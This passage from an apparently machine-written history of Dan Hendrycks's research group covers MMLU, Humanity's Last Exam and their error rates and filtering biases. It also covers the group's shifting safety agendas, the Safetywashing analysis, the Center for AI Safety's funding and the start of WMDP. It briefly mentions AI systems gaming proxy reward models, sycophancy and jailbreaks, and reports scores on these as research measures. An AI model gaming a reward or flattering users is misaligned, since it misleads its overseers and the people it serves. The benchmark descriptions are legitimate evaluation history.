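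Hendrycks and colleagues thought varied pretraining data partly explained the robustness of language models, since RoBERTa had trained on more text than BERT Large and was more robust. The amount of text could not be the full explanation, because GloVe, an older set of word vectors, was trained on about 840 billion tokens and the more robust BERT on only about 3 billion. Making a model larger did not reduce the accuracy it lost under shift, although it did in vision. The group therefore already had evidence from text that broad pretraining helps, while its own image experiments with extra labelled data showed very little benefit.

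In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) later compared ten models on datasets with some noisy examples and found pretrained transformers less robust than older models. This result limits the claim but doesn't contradict it, because handling text from a new source is a different problem from handling noisy examples.

### MMLU

In September 2020, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues published *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, which introduced the exam now called MMLU. The exam soon became far better known than any of the group's image datasets. Basart, Steinhardt and Song, who had all worked on ImageNet-A, were co-authors.

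Their stated reason was that language tests no longer measured much. Models had reached roughly human scores on GLUE (2018) and the harder SuperGLUE (2019), each within about a year of its release. Models were also pretrained on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, and no test covered most of what they might have learned from them.

MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Graduate and undergraduate students collected them by hand from free sources online, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Every subject has at least 100 test questions, each with four options. In one law question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a "no salesmen" sign and a buried explosive injures him. The model has to pick the correct answer about whether he can recover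 damages.

The team tested GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, by showing it up to five solved questions from a subject, followed by a new one. They counted as its answer whichever letter from A to D the model gave the highest probability.

| Test-taker | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| Three smaller versions of GPT-3 | 24.9–26.0% |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 34.5% |
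| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 43.9% |
| UnifiedQA (11 billion parameters) | 48.9% |
| Experts (estimate) | 89.8% |

At release, UnifiedQA scored higher than the 43.9% people usually quote for GPT-3, with far fewer parameters. Its developers had fine-tuned it on other question sets. Hendrycks and colleagues based the expert figure on the 95th percentile of real candidates for exams that publish it, and on educated guesses for the others.

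GPT-3's knowledge was uneven across subjects. It scored 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, and it did better on college medicine (47%) than on elementary mathematics (30%). Its average confidence in a subject could differ from its accuracy by 24 points.

Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU with the lessons of the image tests in mind, though it doesn't measure distribution shift. MMLU has no large training set, so a model must learn the subjects from ordinary text and then answer in a different format. The model therefore can't exploit accidental patterns shared by the training and test questions. Hendrycks and colleagues cite their own ImageNet-A paper on such "spurious cues".

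This design makes memorisation the main worry, because a model's training data from the web may include the exam itself. The team reasoned that if GPT-3 had memorised questions, it would assign them high probability and also answer them well. Across subjects, the correlation between probability and accuracy was negative (−0.43 without solved examples), so the team found no sign of memorisation. The check covers only GPT-3, and later models were trained on web data from after MMLU was put online.

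### Why the group moved in 2020

The move to exams for language models predates CLIP, so CLIP cannot explain it. OpenAI announced CLIP in early 2021, months after MMLU. The MMLU paper links the test's timing to GPT-3. Models with up to 13 billion parameters scored at chance, and according to the paper, meaningful progress on the test had become possible only "in recent months". A broader explanation, inferred from the dates, is that by the spring of 2020 the group had seen pretraining make text models more robust in a way no robustness method had managed for image models, and the most capable general models were language models.

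ImageNet-R came out in the same year, and for a time the group tested models on both images and text.

Hendrycks, Basart, Steinhardt and Song worked on two other tests from this period. ETHICS (2020) tests whether models can predict widely shared moral judgements about everyday situations, and MMLU includes some of its questions. GPT-3 did especially badly on those questions, which worried the authors because they expected future models to need a good grasp of what is legal and ethical. MATH (2021) contains 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, with full solutions and no multiple-choice options. The best models at release solved about 7%. The authors doubted that larger models alone would do much better and called for new algorithms, much as Taori's team had done for images.

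All these predictions of difficulty were soon out of date. By January 2025, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, higher than the estimated score for experts. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models for their users, now lists MATH-500 (a sample from MATH) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) as "legacy" tests in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

### Humanity's Last Exam

After MMLU became saturated, Hendrycks responded with a much harder exam, *Humanity's Last Exam*. By then he directed the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, which organised the project with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. According to Wikipedia, Hendrycks said he got the idea from a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought the existing tests were too easy. Mantas Mazeika, another MMLU author, was also an organiser. Basart was not, nor was Steinhardt, who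 had by then co-founded a research institute. Song appears in the long list of later contributors.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a worldwide call for questions that no leading model could answer. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author. One ecology question is about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, according to the University of Sydney (2026).

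A question passed through four steps:

1. The contributor wrote it with a short, checkable answer and a full solution.
2. The submission system gave it to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and added two more OpenAI models if the question had no picture. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that might be luck.
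3. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees commented, and the contributor revised it.
4. Organisers and expert reviewers approved or rejected it.

The system logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions defeated the models. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the official leaderboard, records that 2,700 public questions survived review, along with a private set for detecting models that have overfitted to the public one. After release, the organisers removed errors that the public reported and questions that a model could answer through a web search, then filled some of the gaps from a reserve. Since April 2025 the exam has had 2,500 questions. (An early version of the paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), gives 3,000.)

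These were the first scores. The last column shows whether the organisers used the model in step 2 for all questions, including those with pictures.

| Model | Accuracy | Used for screening |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | Yes |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | No |
| o1 | 8.0% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | No |
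| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | No |

The models were also badly overconfident. Each had to give a confidence level with its answer, and the typical gap between that level and actual accuracy was 73 to 89 percentage points. Phan and colleagues calculated the gap with code from a 2022 paper by Hendrycks's group on making image classifiers safer.

The organisers thought models could plausibly pass 50% on *Humanity's Last Exam* by the end of 2025. Without tools such as web search, that seems to have taken somewhat longer. On May 1, 2026, the official leaderboard had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 46.4% and GPT-5.4 Pro at 44.3%, according to Wikipedia. The leaderboard's top score has since reached 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39. Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% in August 2026.

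LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*, which collects scores from many sources, lists a higher figure of 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview. But such scores are measured under different conditions. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* notes that the official ranking focuses on models without tools, and that people often mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only part.

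### What filtering does to scores

Step 2 is adversarial filtering, the method behind ImageNet-A, with leading language models in place of the ResNet-50 networks. The organisers call their approach milder than strong adversarial filtering because they didn't delete the questions that models got right on a second try. Both tests still started from items that models of the time got wrong, which affects their scores in several ways.

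Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low first scores are partly a product of their method. They attribute the scores above zero to randomness in models' answers. A question that a model solves half the time has an even chance of getting past that model in screening, and if it does, the model will still solve it half the time in the real test. Phan and colleagues therefore warn against reading progress into small differences near zero.

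Filtering also distorts rankings. Suppose models A and B can each answer 600 out of 1,000 questions, 500 of them the same. Removing the questions A answers correctly leaves 400, on which A scores zero and B scores 25%, although the two were equally good. If B were a close relative of A and shared 590 of its correct answers, B would score only 2.5%. Something similar happened with ImageNet-A, on which DenseNet-121 also did badly even though it wasn't used in the filtering. Humanity's Last Exam spreads the handicap over models from three companies, but models that weren't used in the screening still have an advantage. DeepSeek-R1's half-point lead over o1 is therefore no evidence that it was the better model, even apart from the difference in questions.

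A filtered test can also make later progress look sudden. The filter pushes one generation of models' scores close to zero but doesn't hold down the scores of the next generation, which makes different mistakes. ImageNet-A scores rose steeply in this way once models were better than ResNet-50. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose from 13% to 55% in less than two years. Much of that is real improvement, but scores on an unfiltered test of the same subjects would have started higher and risen more slowly.

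Finally, filtering concentrates errors. If a question's official answer is wrong, a model that solves it correctly "fails", so the question passes. Let e be the share of submissions with a wrong official answer, and q the chance that a sound question defeats all the models. If wrong answers always pass, their share among the survivors is:

e ÷ (e + (1 − e) · q)

Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts, or 3,500, had a wrong answer. All 3,500 would be among the 13,000 that passed, so 27% of the questions reaching reviewers would have wrong answers. The 5% is invented, but any realistic error rate would rise in the same way. Mishra and colleagues found a related problem when they used adversarial filtering to choose training data, because noisy examples fooled the filter.

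People therefore have to catch the errors afterwards, which was much easier for pictures than for exam questions. A graduate student can see at a glance whether a photograph shows a dragonfly. Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam did not have to check a solution in full if doing so would take more than five minutes, which was surely the case for many solutions.

The two tests also differ in what a failure means. People found ImageNet-A easy, so a classifier that failed it was missing something ordinary. Hardly anyone could pass Humanity's Last Exam, and a model that fails it may only lack specialist knowledge. The newer *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is closer to ImageNet-A. It contains 544 prompts that are easy for people and surprising for a leading model to fail, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five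 best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When they had to succeed every time, over repeated attempts and close variants of a prompt, they averaged 85.8%. Most of the remaining errors were in visual perception.

### Wrong answers and disputed ones

MMLU had no adversarial filter, but it has errors too. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked a sample of questions by hand and estimated that about 6.5% of all the questions contain an error. In virology, 57% of the questions they examined did. At the overall error rate, a perfect model would score about 94%, so once models passed 90%, much of the remaining gap to 100% was noise. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that faulty answers from MMLU-Pro reappear in newer benchmarks, whose makers assume the original labels are correct.

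For Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers asked for written solutions and expert reviews, a much stricter process than the one students had used to gather MMLU's questions. Critics still found many faults. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research.

Phan and colleagues give lower figures. Before release, reviewers from leading US universities had checked a sample of 200 questions, and the original contributors could defend their answers. The organisers removed or revised questions with the kinds of fault the reviewers found, then audited a second sample of 200 and estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set. They also reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, as the critics had proposed, and found disagreement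 on about 18%. This rose to 25% when they counted a question as disputed if even one reviewer dissented, which they say is close to the critics' method. They add that some answers rest on a contributor's unpublished experiments, which a reviewer can't look up, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

The difference in method explains much of the gap between the two estimates. But 15.4% is still high for a test whose makers promised "unambiguous" answers. An answer that nobody else can check is also a weak basis for marking a model wrong.

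In February 2026, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger check that covered all 2,500 questions and used outside experts, several AI models and a final panel.

| Verdict | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as published | 668 | 27% |
| Revised, then approved | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 73% figure is not the share of questions that were wrong, because the reviewers approved a question unchanged only if they saw no serious ambiguity, some of the faults they recorded were notation errors, and "uncertain" often meant that they lacked the right specialist. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or official answer had been faulty.

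The size of that second gain suggests that many of the corrections are right. It is not independent proof, because Zhai and colleagues had used models' answers to help find suspicious questions, which may have biased the corrections towards models' answers. The team also works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Even so, a shift of 7 to 10 points is large compared with the gaps in the official ranking, where second, third and fourth place are less than half a point apart.

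The organisers now maintain HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they update with corrections from the community. For the September 17, 2026 release, they also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their reserve. This keeps the test useful for longer, but scores on different versions are no longer directly comparable. Artificial Analysis has moved the original exam to its legacy list and uses a 1,000-question version, HLE-Diamond, in its current index.

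### Do the exams serve safety?

Another objection is that these exams steer research towards capability more than safety. A model that scores higher on MMLU or Humanity's Last Exam knows more, but it may also be more dangerous. Once scores are public, developers try to raise them. The DCLM team used MMLU as one of its main scores to look for the best training data, and Mizrahi's team at Apple chose web text because it resembled benchmarks.

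The MMLU paper encouraged some of this. After reporting GPT-3's poor results on law and morality, it said researchers should "especially aim to increase accuracy on these tasks". It gave a safety reason, describing high scores there as crucial for aligning future systems with human values. Such knowledge is probably necessary for good conduct but far from sufficient, since a model can know the law and still help someone break it.

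In Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues argue that scientists and policymakers need a common measure of what AI can do to discuss its risks and how to govern it. They add that a high score would not by itself show that a model can do research on its own. They barred questions related to weapons of mass destruction, which Hendrycks's group had already covered in a separate test, WMDP.

This is a good case for measuring capability, and regulators do need such a measure if they want to act before models become dangerous. But the worry about targets remains, because developers can use the same public leaderboard as policymakers to decide what to improve. The private questions can expose a model that has memorised the public ones, but developers still have just as much reason to pursue a higher score. It is hard to know how much the exams have sped up progress, since companies had plenty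 of other tests to compete on.

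## How Dan Hendrycks's group chose which safety problems to work on

Hendrycks has warned other researchers against speeding up AI in the name of safety. Between 2021 and 2024, he and his co-authors wrote three documents about which safety problems deserve attention, and they gave robustness to unfamiliar data less priority over time. It had its own section in 2021 but was missing from the list in 2022. In 2024 the group cited it as research that may not differ enough from simply making models more capable.

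### 2021: rare events still on the list

In September 2021 Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, divided safety research into four areas:

- robustness (withstanding unusual events and attacks)
- monitoring (spotting dangers, such as hidden functions in a model)
- alignment (giving models goals that reflect human values)
- systemic safety (using machine learning against wider dangers, such as cyberattacks)

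The four authors included people from both sides of the 2020 dispute about natural shifts. Nicholas Carlini had worked on effective robustness, while Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt had worked on ImageNet-R. The fourth author was John Schulman of OpenAI.

Hendrycks's group listed adversaries and "Black Swans" as separate robustness problems. Black Swans are rare, extreme events that nobody planned for. Their example from finance is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. Their example from driving is a self-driving car that has to obey a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, but not one that is printed on a shirt or that a traffic officer is holding upside down.

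Hendrycks and his co-authors asked for new benchmarks with more extreme distribution shifts than the image tests had measured. They wanted "wild" shifts that cause large drops in accuracy, including events that people find hard too. They also wanted tests of agents that competently do the wrong thing, such as a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight but picks the wrong destination.

The paper came out almost nine months after OpenAI released CLIP, but Hendrycks and his coauthors did not think web data had solved the problem. They wrote that existing massive datasets were "not enough to ensure robustness", because driving systems trained on petabytes of road data still failed in unusual situations. Their position was still close to Radford's, since they accepted that data and model size largely determine performance and proposed, among other things, creating "highly unusual but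 helpful data sources".

Hendrycks explained some of the thinking behind the paper in comments for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research. He had started collecting ideas for it five years earlier. A version written in the autumn of 2020 would have been much less clear, he says, because it "took around a year after GPT-3 to become reoriented". OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, so the year he describes includes the release of CLIP, but he names only GPT-3 as the cause.

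His other aim was to get more than a third of all machine-learning researchers working on safety. He thought interesting problems and prestige would attract them, rather than philosophical arguments. The paper therefore avoids the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which he thought would put most academics off. It refers to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, only indirectly, with phrases like "permanent catastrophe". He also warned that the field would not grow if it ignored near-term problems.

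The list was therefore partly a way to reach mainstream researchers, who already recognised unusual road scenes as a problem. But Hendrycks also gave a reason connected to existential risk. He wrote that it is hard to be safe without high reliability, and that no classifier could yet reliably read atypical handwritten digits. A powerful system that goes wrong in a new situation could start pursuing the wrong goal. He added that robustness to rare events was "a simpler problem on the way to adversarial robustness".

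### 2022: only adversaries remain

Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside covered many of the same topics in the 2022 post *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*. They wrote it for the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already worried about existential risk, so they could discuss the subject openly. The post describes twelve research areas: four in alignment, four in monitoring, three in systemic safety and only one in robustness, which is adversarial robustness.

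Each area gets a rating of one to three dots for importance, neglectedness (how few people work on it) and tractability (how much progress to expect). The 2021 paper had used the same criteria in an appendix. Two dots for importance meant that progress directly reduces the risk of a potential permanent catastrophe, and three dots meant that it directly reduces the risk of a more plausible permanent catastrophe. One dot for neglectedness meant that the problem was among the ten most researched at leading conferences.

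| Problem | Year | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and extreme events | 2021 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Adversarial robustness | 2021 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Adversarial robustness | 2022 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection (flagging unusual inputs or behaviour) | 2021 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Anomaly detection | 2022 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Power-averseness (models that avoid gaining needless power) | 2022 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

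In 2021, rare events were as important and tractable a problem as adversarial robustness, and fewer people were working on them. These criteria alone would not have justified dropping rare events.

The 2022 post also applies a test for capabilities externalities, which are side effects that make models more capable in general. For every area, Hendrycks and Woodside ask two opposite questions:

1. How much would general progress in AI help with this problem?
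2. How much would progress on this problem help general AI?

Hendrycks's group favored safety problems that general AI progress would hardly help solve, and that a large research community could work on while hardly speeding up AI. Hendrycks and Woodside think these criteria matter most when many people join an area, as Hendrycks wanted.

Hendrycks's group also uses the test to narrow problems. For example, they include honesty but not truthfulness. A model is honest if it says only what it believes, and truthful if what it says is true. Making a model more truthful usually means making it more accurate, which ordinary AI research already tries to do, whereas a model can become more honest without learning anything new.

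Adversarial robustness easily meets the group's criteria, at least for images, because general progress in AI barely improves it and the usual defence, training on adversarial examples, lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Hendrycks and Woodside care about it mainly because they expect that developers will one day train an AI agent to earn high scores from a second model that stands in for human values. The agent might then engage in what they call proxy gaming, finding inputs that the second model wrongly scores highly, much as an attacker finds an image that fools a classifier.

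Hendrycks and Woodside don't explain why non-adversarial shift is missing, but the omission doesn't mean they thought the problem was over. Their definition of robustness still covers "abnormal, unforeseen, unusual" events, and they deny that more data had solved the problem of reliability. They write that Tesla was using petabytes of driving data, "and yet the problem remains unsolved".

The externalities test is the most likely explanation, judging by the group's rules. They restricted the list to problems where researchers can avoid making models more capable, and by 2022 the most effective known way to improve results on natural shifts was to train a better general model on broader data. They noticed a similar problem in text, where training on natural adversarial examples written by people seemed to improve general capabilities. Hendrycks may also have thought that work on adversarial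 robustness would cover rare events, since he called them a simpler step towards it. Some of the old subject survived under monitoring, because the post describes anomaly detection as a way to catch "unexpected rare events", though this means noticing an unfamiliar situation and calling a person rather than handling it correctly.

Hendrycks came closer to giving a reason in a talk the next year, *Surveying Safety Research Directions* (2023). He described a researcher who trains a model on ten times more data, sees a safety score rise and announces an improvement in safety. He said the score rose only because the model had become smarter in general. He also doubted that a paper on raising ImageNet accuracy could count as safety research. Researchers who rely on such trends, he said, are making "a lot of noise while we wait for the models to get larger". He wanted them to publish a capability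 score beside every safety score, to show that the two can change independently.

The robustness part of the talk covers proxy gaming and attacks, including one derived from ImageNet-C. Hendrycks's group had moved from measuring the average case to looking for the worst one. Random simulated snow on a picture often fails to fool a classifier, Hendrycks said, but an attacker who searches for the worst possible arrangement of snow can fool it badly.

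### 2024: a way to measure the overlap

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to measure which safety problems overlap with capabilities. Until then, judgements about the overlap had rested on argument. Hendrycks contributed the idea for the paper and made the main decisions about how to present it. The title is their word for passing off an improvement in capabilities as an improvement in safety.

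Their method has four steps:

1. Run many models on many tests of general ability. The team used 12 tests, including MMLU, on 26 chat models, and repeated the analysis for base models, which have not had the extra training that makes a chatbot.
2. Rescale each test so that its average is 0 and its variance 1. This gives a table of scores, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test.
3. Find the set of weights, one per test, that spreads the models out as much as possible. This is called the first principal component, PC₁. A model's capabilities score is its weighted total, B · PC₁.
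4. Rank the models by capabilities score and by their score on a safety test, and compute how well the two rankings agree.

The last number, the capabilities correlation, is 100% if the rankings are identical, about 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

Here is an invented example with five models, two ability tests and two safety tests:

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capabilities score | Safety test P | Safety test Q |
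|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | −2.06 | 35 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 50 | −0.50 | 42 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 40 | −0.35 | 40 | 45 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 0.85 | 55 | 65 |
| E | 70 | 80 | 2.06 | 61 | 55 |

Both ability tests average 50, with standard deviations of 14.1 and 20. Model B is therefore 0.71 standard deviations below average in maths and exactly average in knowledge. Because there are only two tests and their scores rise together, PC₁ gives each a weight of 0.71, so model B's score is 0.71 × (−0.71) + 0.71 × 0 = −0.50.

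The rank correlation, known as Spearman's, is:

correlation = 1 − 6 · Σd² ÷ (n · (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Test P ranks the models in the same order as the capabilities score, except that B and C swap places, so the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. On test Q the sum is 18 and the correlation is 10%. A developer who simply trained a more capable model could expect a higher score on P, but not on Q.

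In the real data, PC₁ captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. The average correlation between pairs of ability tests was 67.5%, so a safety test that correlates about that strongly with general ability is no more distinct from it than another ability test would be. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low. In the results below, a higher score always means a safer model. For the image tests and the calibration test, the team used accuracy instead of the capabilities score.

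| Safety test | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 97.9% |
| ETHICS (recognising everyday moral judgements) | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (resisting common misconceptions) | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench (giving answers that people prefer) | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval (treating groups alike in decisions) | 33.2% |
| Calibration on MMLU (confidence that matches accuracy) | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that people write to get around a model's safeguards | −31.4% |
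| Resisting computed attacks on ImageNet pictures | −41.8% |
| Avoiding sycophancy, or repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

About half of the safety tests were highly correlated with general ability, but scores on WMDP, the group's test of hazardous knowledge, got worse as models became more capable.

Hendrycks, Basart and Steinhardt built two of the tests with the worst results, ImageNet-A and ETHICS. The ImageNet-A result is more striking because the team designed that test to expose failures that ordinary accuracy scores don't show. Ren and colleagues think it may have measured something distinct in earlier models but now hardly differs from a general accuracy test.

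The capabilities correlation is closely related to effective robustness, but the correlation measures how closely all the models follow a trend, while effective robustness measures how far one model is above it. Even with a correlation as high as ImageNet-A's 97.9%, a model can therefore have some effective robustness, scoring higher on ImageNet-A than its ImageNet accuracy predicts.

### What the numbers changed

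Readers can use the measurements to check some of the judgements from 2022. Hendrycks and Woodside had advised against the Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's confidence levels are, because it mixes calibration with accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. But the Brier score adds a term p(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right, which penalizes the first model by 0.09 and the second by 0.24. Across the chat models, results on the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on MMLU, compared with 20.1% for a measure that omits that term.

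In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside had called capabilities externalities "readily avoidable" in work on moral decision-making. Later measurements suggest that this depends on the test. Scores on ETHICS, which tests what a model knows about morality, rose with general ability, while scores on MACHIAVELLI, which measures what a model does in text adventure games, had a correlation of −49.9% with it. Results for adversarial robustness also depended on the test. Scores on fixed collections of difficult items, such as ImageNet-A, rose with general ability, but robustness to attacks that search for a model's weaknesses did not.

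Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should leave problems highly correlated with capabilities to the rest of the field. They argue that companies will improve these properties anyway as models get better, so safety researchers will achieve more on problems that persist or get worse. Citing ImageNet-A, they give distribution-shift robustness as an example of patching the flaws of current systems, which they think may not be distinct enough from capabilities work. This is the clearest reason on record for the group's move away from its early subject, but it comes two years after the subject disappeared from the list.

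They also think later researchers dropped a useful precaution. ImageNet-C came with a relative score that subtracts a model's errors on ordinary images, but subsequent work "drifted away from these metrics", and they cite the CLIP paper as an example. That is a little unfair to Radford and colleagues, who compared CLIP with an ordinary network of the same ImageNet accuracy to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. The criticism applies better to later papers that report only raw scores on the shifted sets.

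ImageNet-A scores rise with general ability, but this is little evidence that more capable models will handle the upside-down stop sign or the old retina camera, because the test doesn't contain them. In 2021 Hendrycks and his co-authors had asked for benchmarks of exactly such events, and *Safetywashing* includes none. It shows that better models solved the existing tests, but not that they will solve the underlying problem. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, their summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) accept that a test highly correlated with general ability may fail to capture the property it was meant to measure.

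### Correlation or slope?

A commenter on that summary, nostalgebraist, objected that the team may have chosen the wrong statistic. A company can use a test for safetywashing only if its score rises a lot when the model gets better, and that is what a slope measures. For an ordinary correlation r, the slope of the line through the data is:

slope = r · (spread of safety scores) ÷ (spread of capabilities scores)

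Two safety tests can have the same correlation with capabilities scores, say 0.9, but very different slopes. If capabilities scores have a standard deviation of 3 and scores on one test have a standard deviation of 15 points, the slope is 4.5, and a model that is 4 units more capable will gain 18 points. If scores on the other test have a standard deviation of 1 point, the same model will gain only 1.2 points, which is too little to advertise as a breakthrough. Nostalgebraist suggested that the team report the variance of scores across models along with the correlation, or use the slope alone.

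Adam Khoja, a co-author who posts as adamk, largely agreed. He replied that the team had chosen correlations to have one standard measure for all the tests, and had not thought much about whether slopes would be better. He accepted that variance was the more natural way to put the point. If scores hardly differ between models, a method that improves safety will usually stand out, even when the correlation is high. He added that a test can also have low variance for reasons unrelated to its quality.

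This answer amounts to conceding the objection, but it doesn't overturn the main results. ImageNet-A clearly has a high correlation and, as Taori's team had found, a steep slope. But the label "liable to safetywashing" may be wrong for a test with a high correlation and little spread.

A second commenter, shash42, raised what may be the more serious problem, which is that the correlations describe a particular set of models, not the tests. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, which could produce a correlation even if capability did nothing for safety. Someone could also get a lower correlation by choosing which models to include.

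Khoja agreed that the figures depend on the choice of models and tests, and called them a starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow. He thought the method works best within a class of models trained with the same techniques.

The paper's appendix shows how much the choice of models matters. On one test of social bias, the correlation is 30.8% for base models and −37.3% for chat models. For jailbreak resistance, it is −79.2% for base models and −31.4% for chat models. The choice of models probably also accounts for some of the −41.8% correlation for adversarial attacks on ImageNet images, because the team tested models with varying amounts of adversarial training, which raises robustness and lowers ordinary accuracy.

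Khoja and his co-authors also limit their argument to tests on which researchers try to optimise performance. They exempt "diagnostic" tests, which show whether models have reached some level of ability. Humanity's Last Exam, which the group released the following year, would count as diagnostic, although developers also compete on it.

### The Center for AI Safety

In 2022, while finishing his doctorate at Berkeley, Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety. In *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, the non-profit describes its work as doing research, building the field of safety researchers and advocating safety standards. Most of the *Safetywashing* team worked there.

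Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, was a major early funder of the Center for AI Safety. It lists its first grant on its page *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. The foundation Good Ventures lists two more, in *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* and *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*. The Longterm Wiki lists a fourth, in text copied from Open Philanthropy.

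| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Fellowship for philosophers, workshop on adversarial robustness, competition prizes |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | "Exit grant", to cover about one year of operations |

The four grants add up to about $12.5 million in twelve months.

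The Center also gave other researchers free use of a large computing cluster. Its *Compute Cluster* page describes 256 A100 graphics processors and a support team, and says that many researchers outside industry cannot otherwise afford to work with advanced models. The application form says the cluster is mainly for professors. For suitable topics, the page refers applicants to the 2021 paper "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety". The paper had come to guide who could use the cluster, which fitted Hendrycks's plan to attract mainstream researchers with more than arguments.

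### Belief, money and computing power

Funding is a poor explanation for the change in topics, because Hendrycks had published both lists of problems before the Center received its first grant from Open Philanthropy. He held one of Open Philanthropy's AI fellowships when he wrote the 2021 paper, but that paper still included rare events. The group also kept the same priorities after the exit grant. Funding does help to explain how a graduate student's research agenda became an organisation with its own staff. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have an incentive to describe their work as safety research to appeal to grant-makers, and this incentive also applies to the Center's researchers.

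Computing power probably affected what the group could do more than what it wanted to do. In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside noted that academics rarely studied adversarial robustness in large systems because they lacked the hardware, and the Center's cluster reduced that problem. The cluster could also have supported the kind of work Schmidt's group was doing, since it could have completed one of the largest DataComp runs in roughly a week, but the Center chose to divide it among safety projects.

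The reason with the most direct support is belief in catastrophic risk. By his own account, Hendrycks went into AI to reduce existential risk, on the advice of Bastian Stern, who later worked at Open Philanthropy. He had also considered a career in trading, to earn money to give away. He says he spent one week on general capabilities to gain some freedom in his research, during which he created GELU, a component that many language models have since used, and then turned to safety.

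Hendrycks held this belief before ImageNet-C, so it can't by itself explain why he changed subject around 2021. By then he had new evidence about which problems better models would solve anyway. Schmidt saw much the same evidence and set out to build better data. Hendrycks wanted safety to improve faster than capabilities, so he took it as a reason to leave that work to others.

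## Testing for and removing hazardous knowledge

Hendrycks's group preferred to work on safety problems that persist or get worse as models improve. A clear example is hazardous knowledge, which could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. A model that learns more biology from the web will usually learn more hazardous knowledge too, unless someone prevents it.

In March 2024 a team led from the Center for AI Safety published a test for hazardous knowledge, called WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), and a method for removing such knowledge from a trained model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe both. Hendrycks was the senior author and Basart a co-author. (The first author is Nathaniel Li, not the Jeffrey Li who worked on DCLM.)

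### Writing a public test of dangerous subjects

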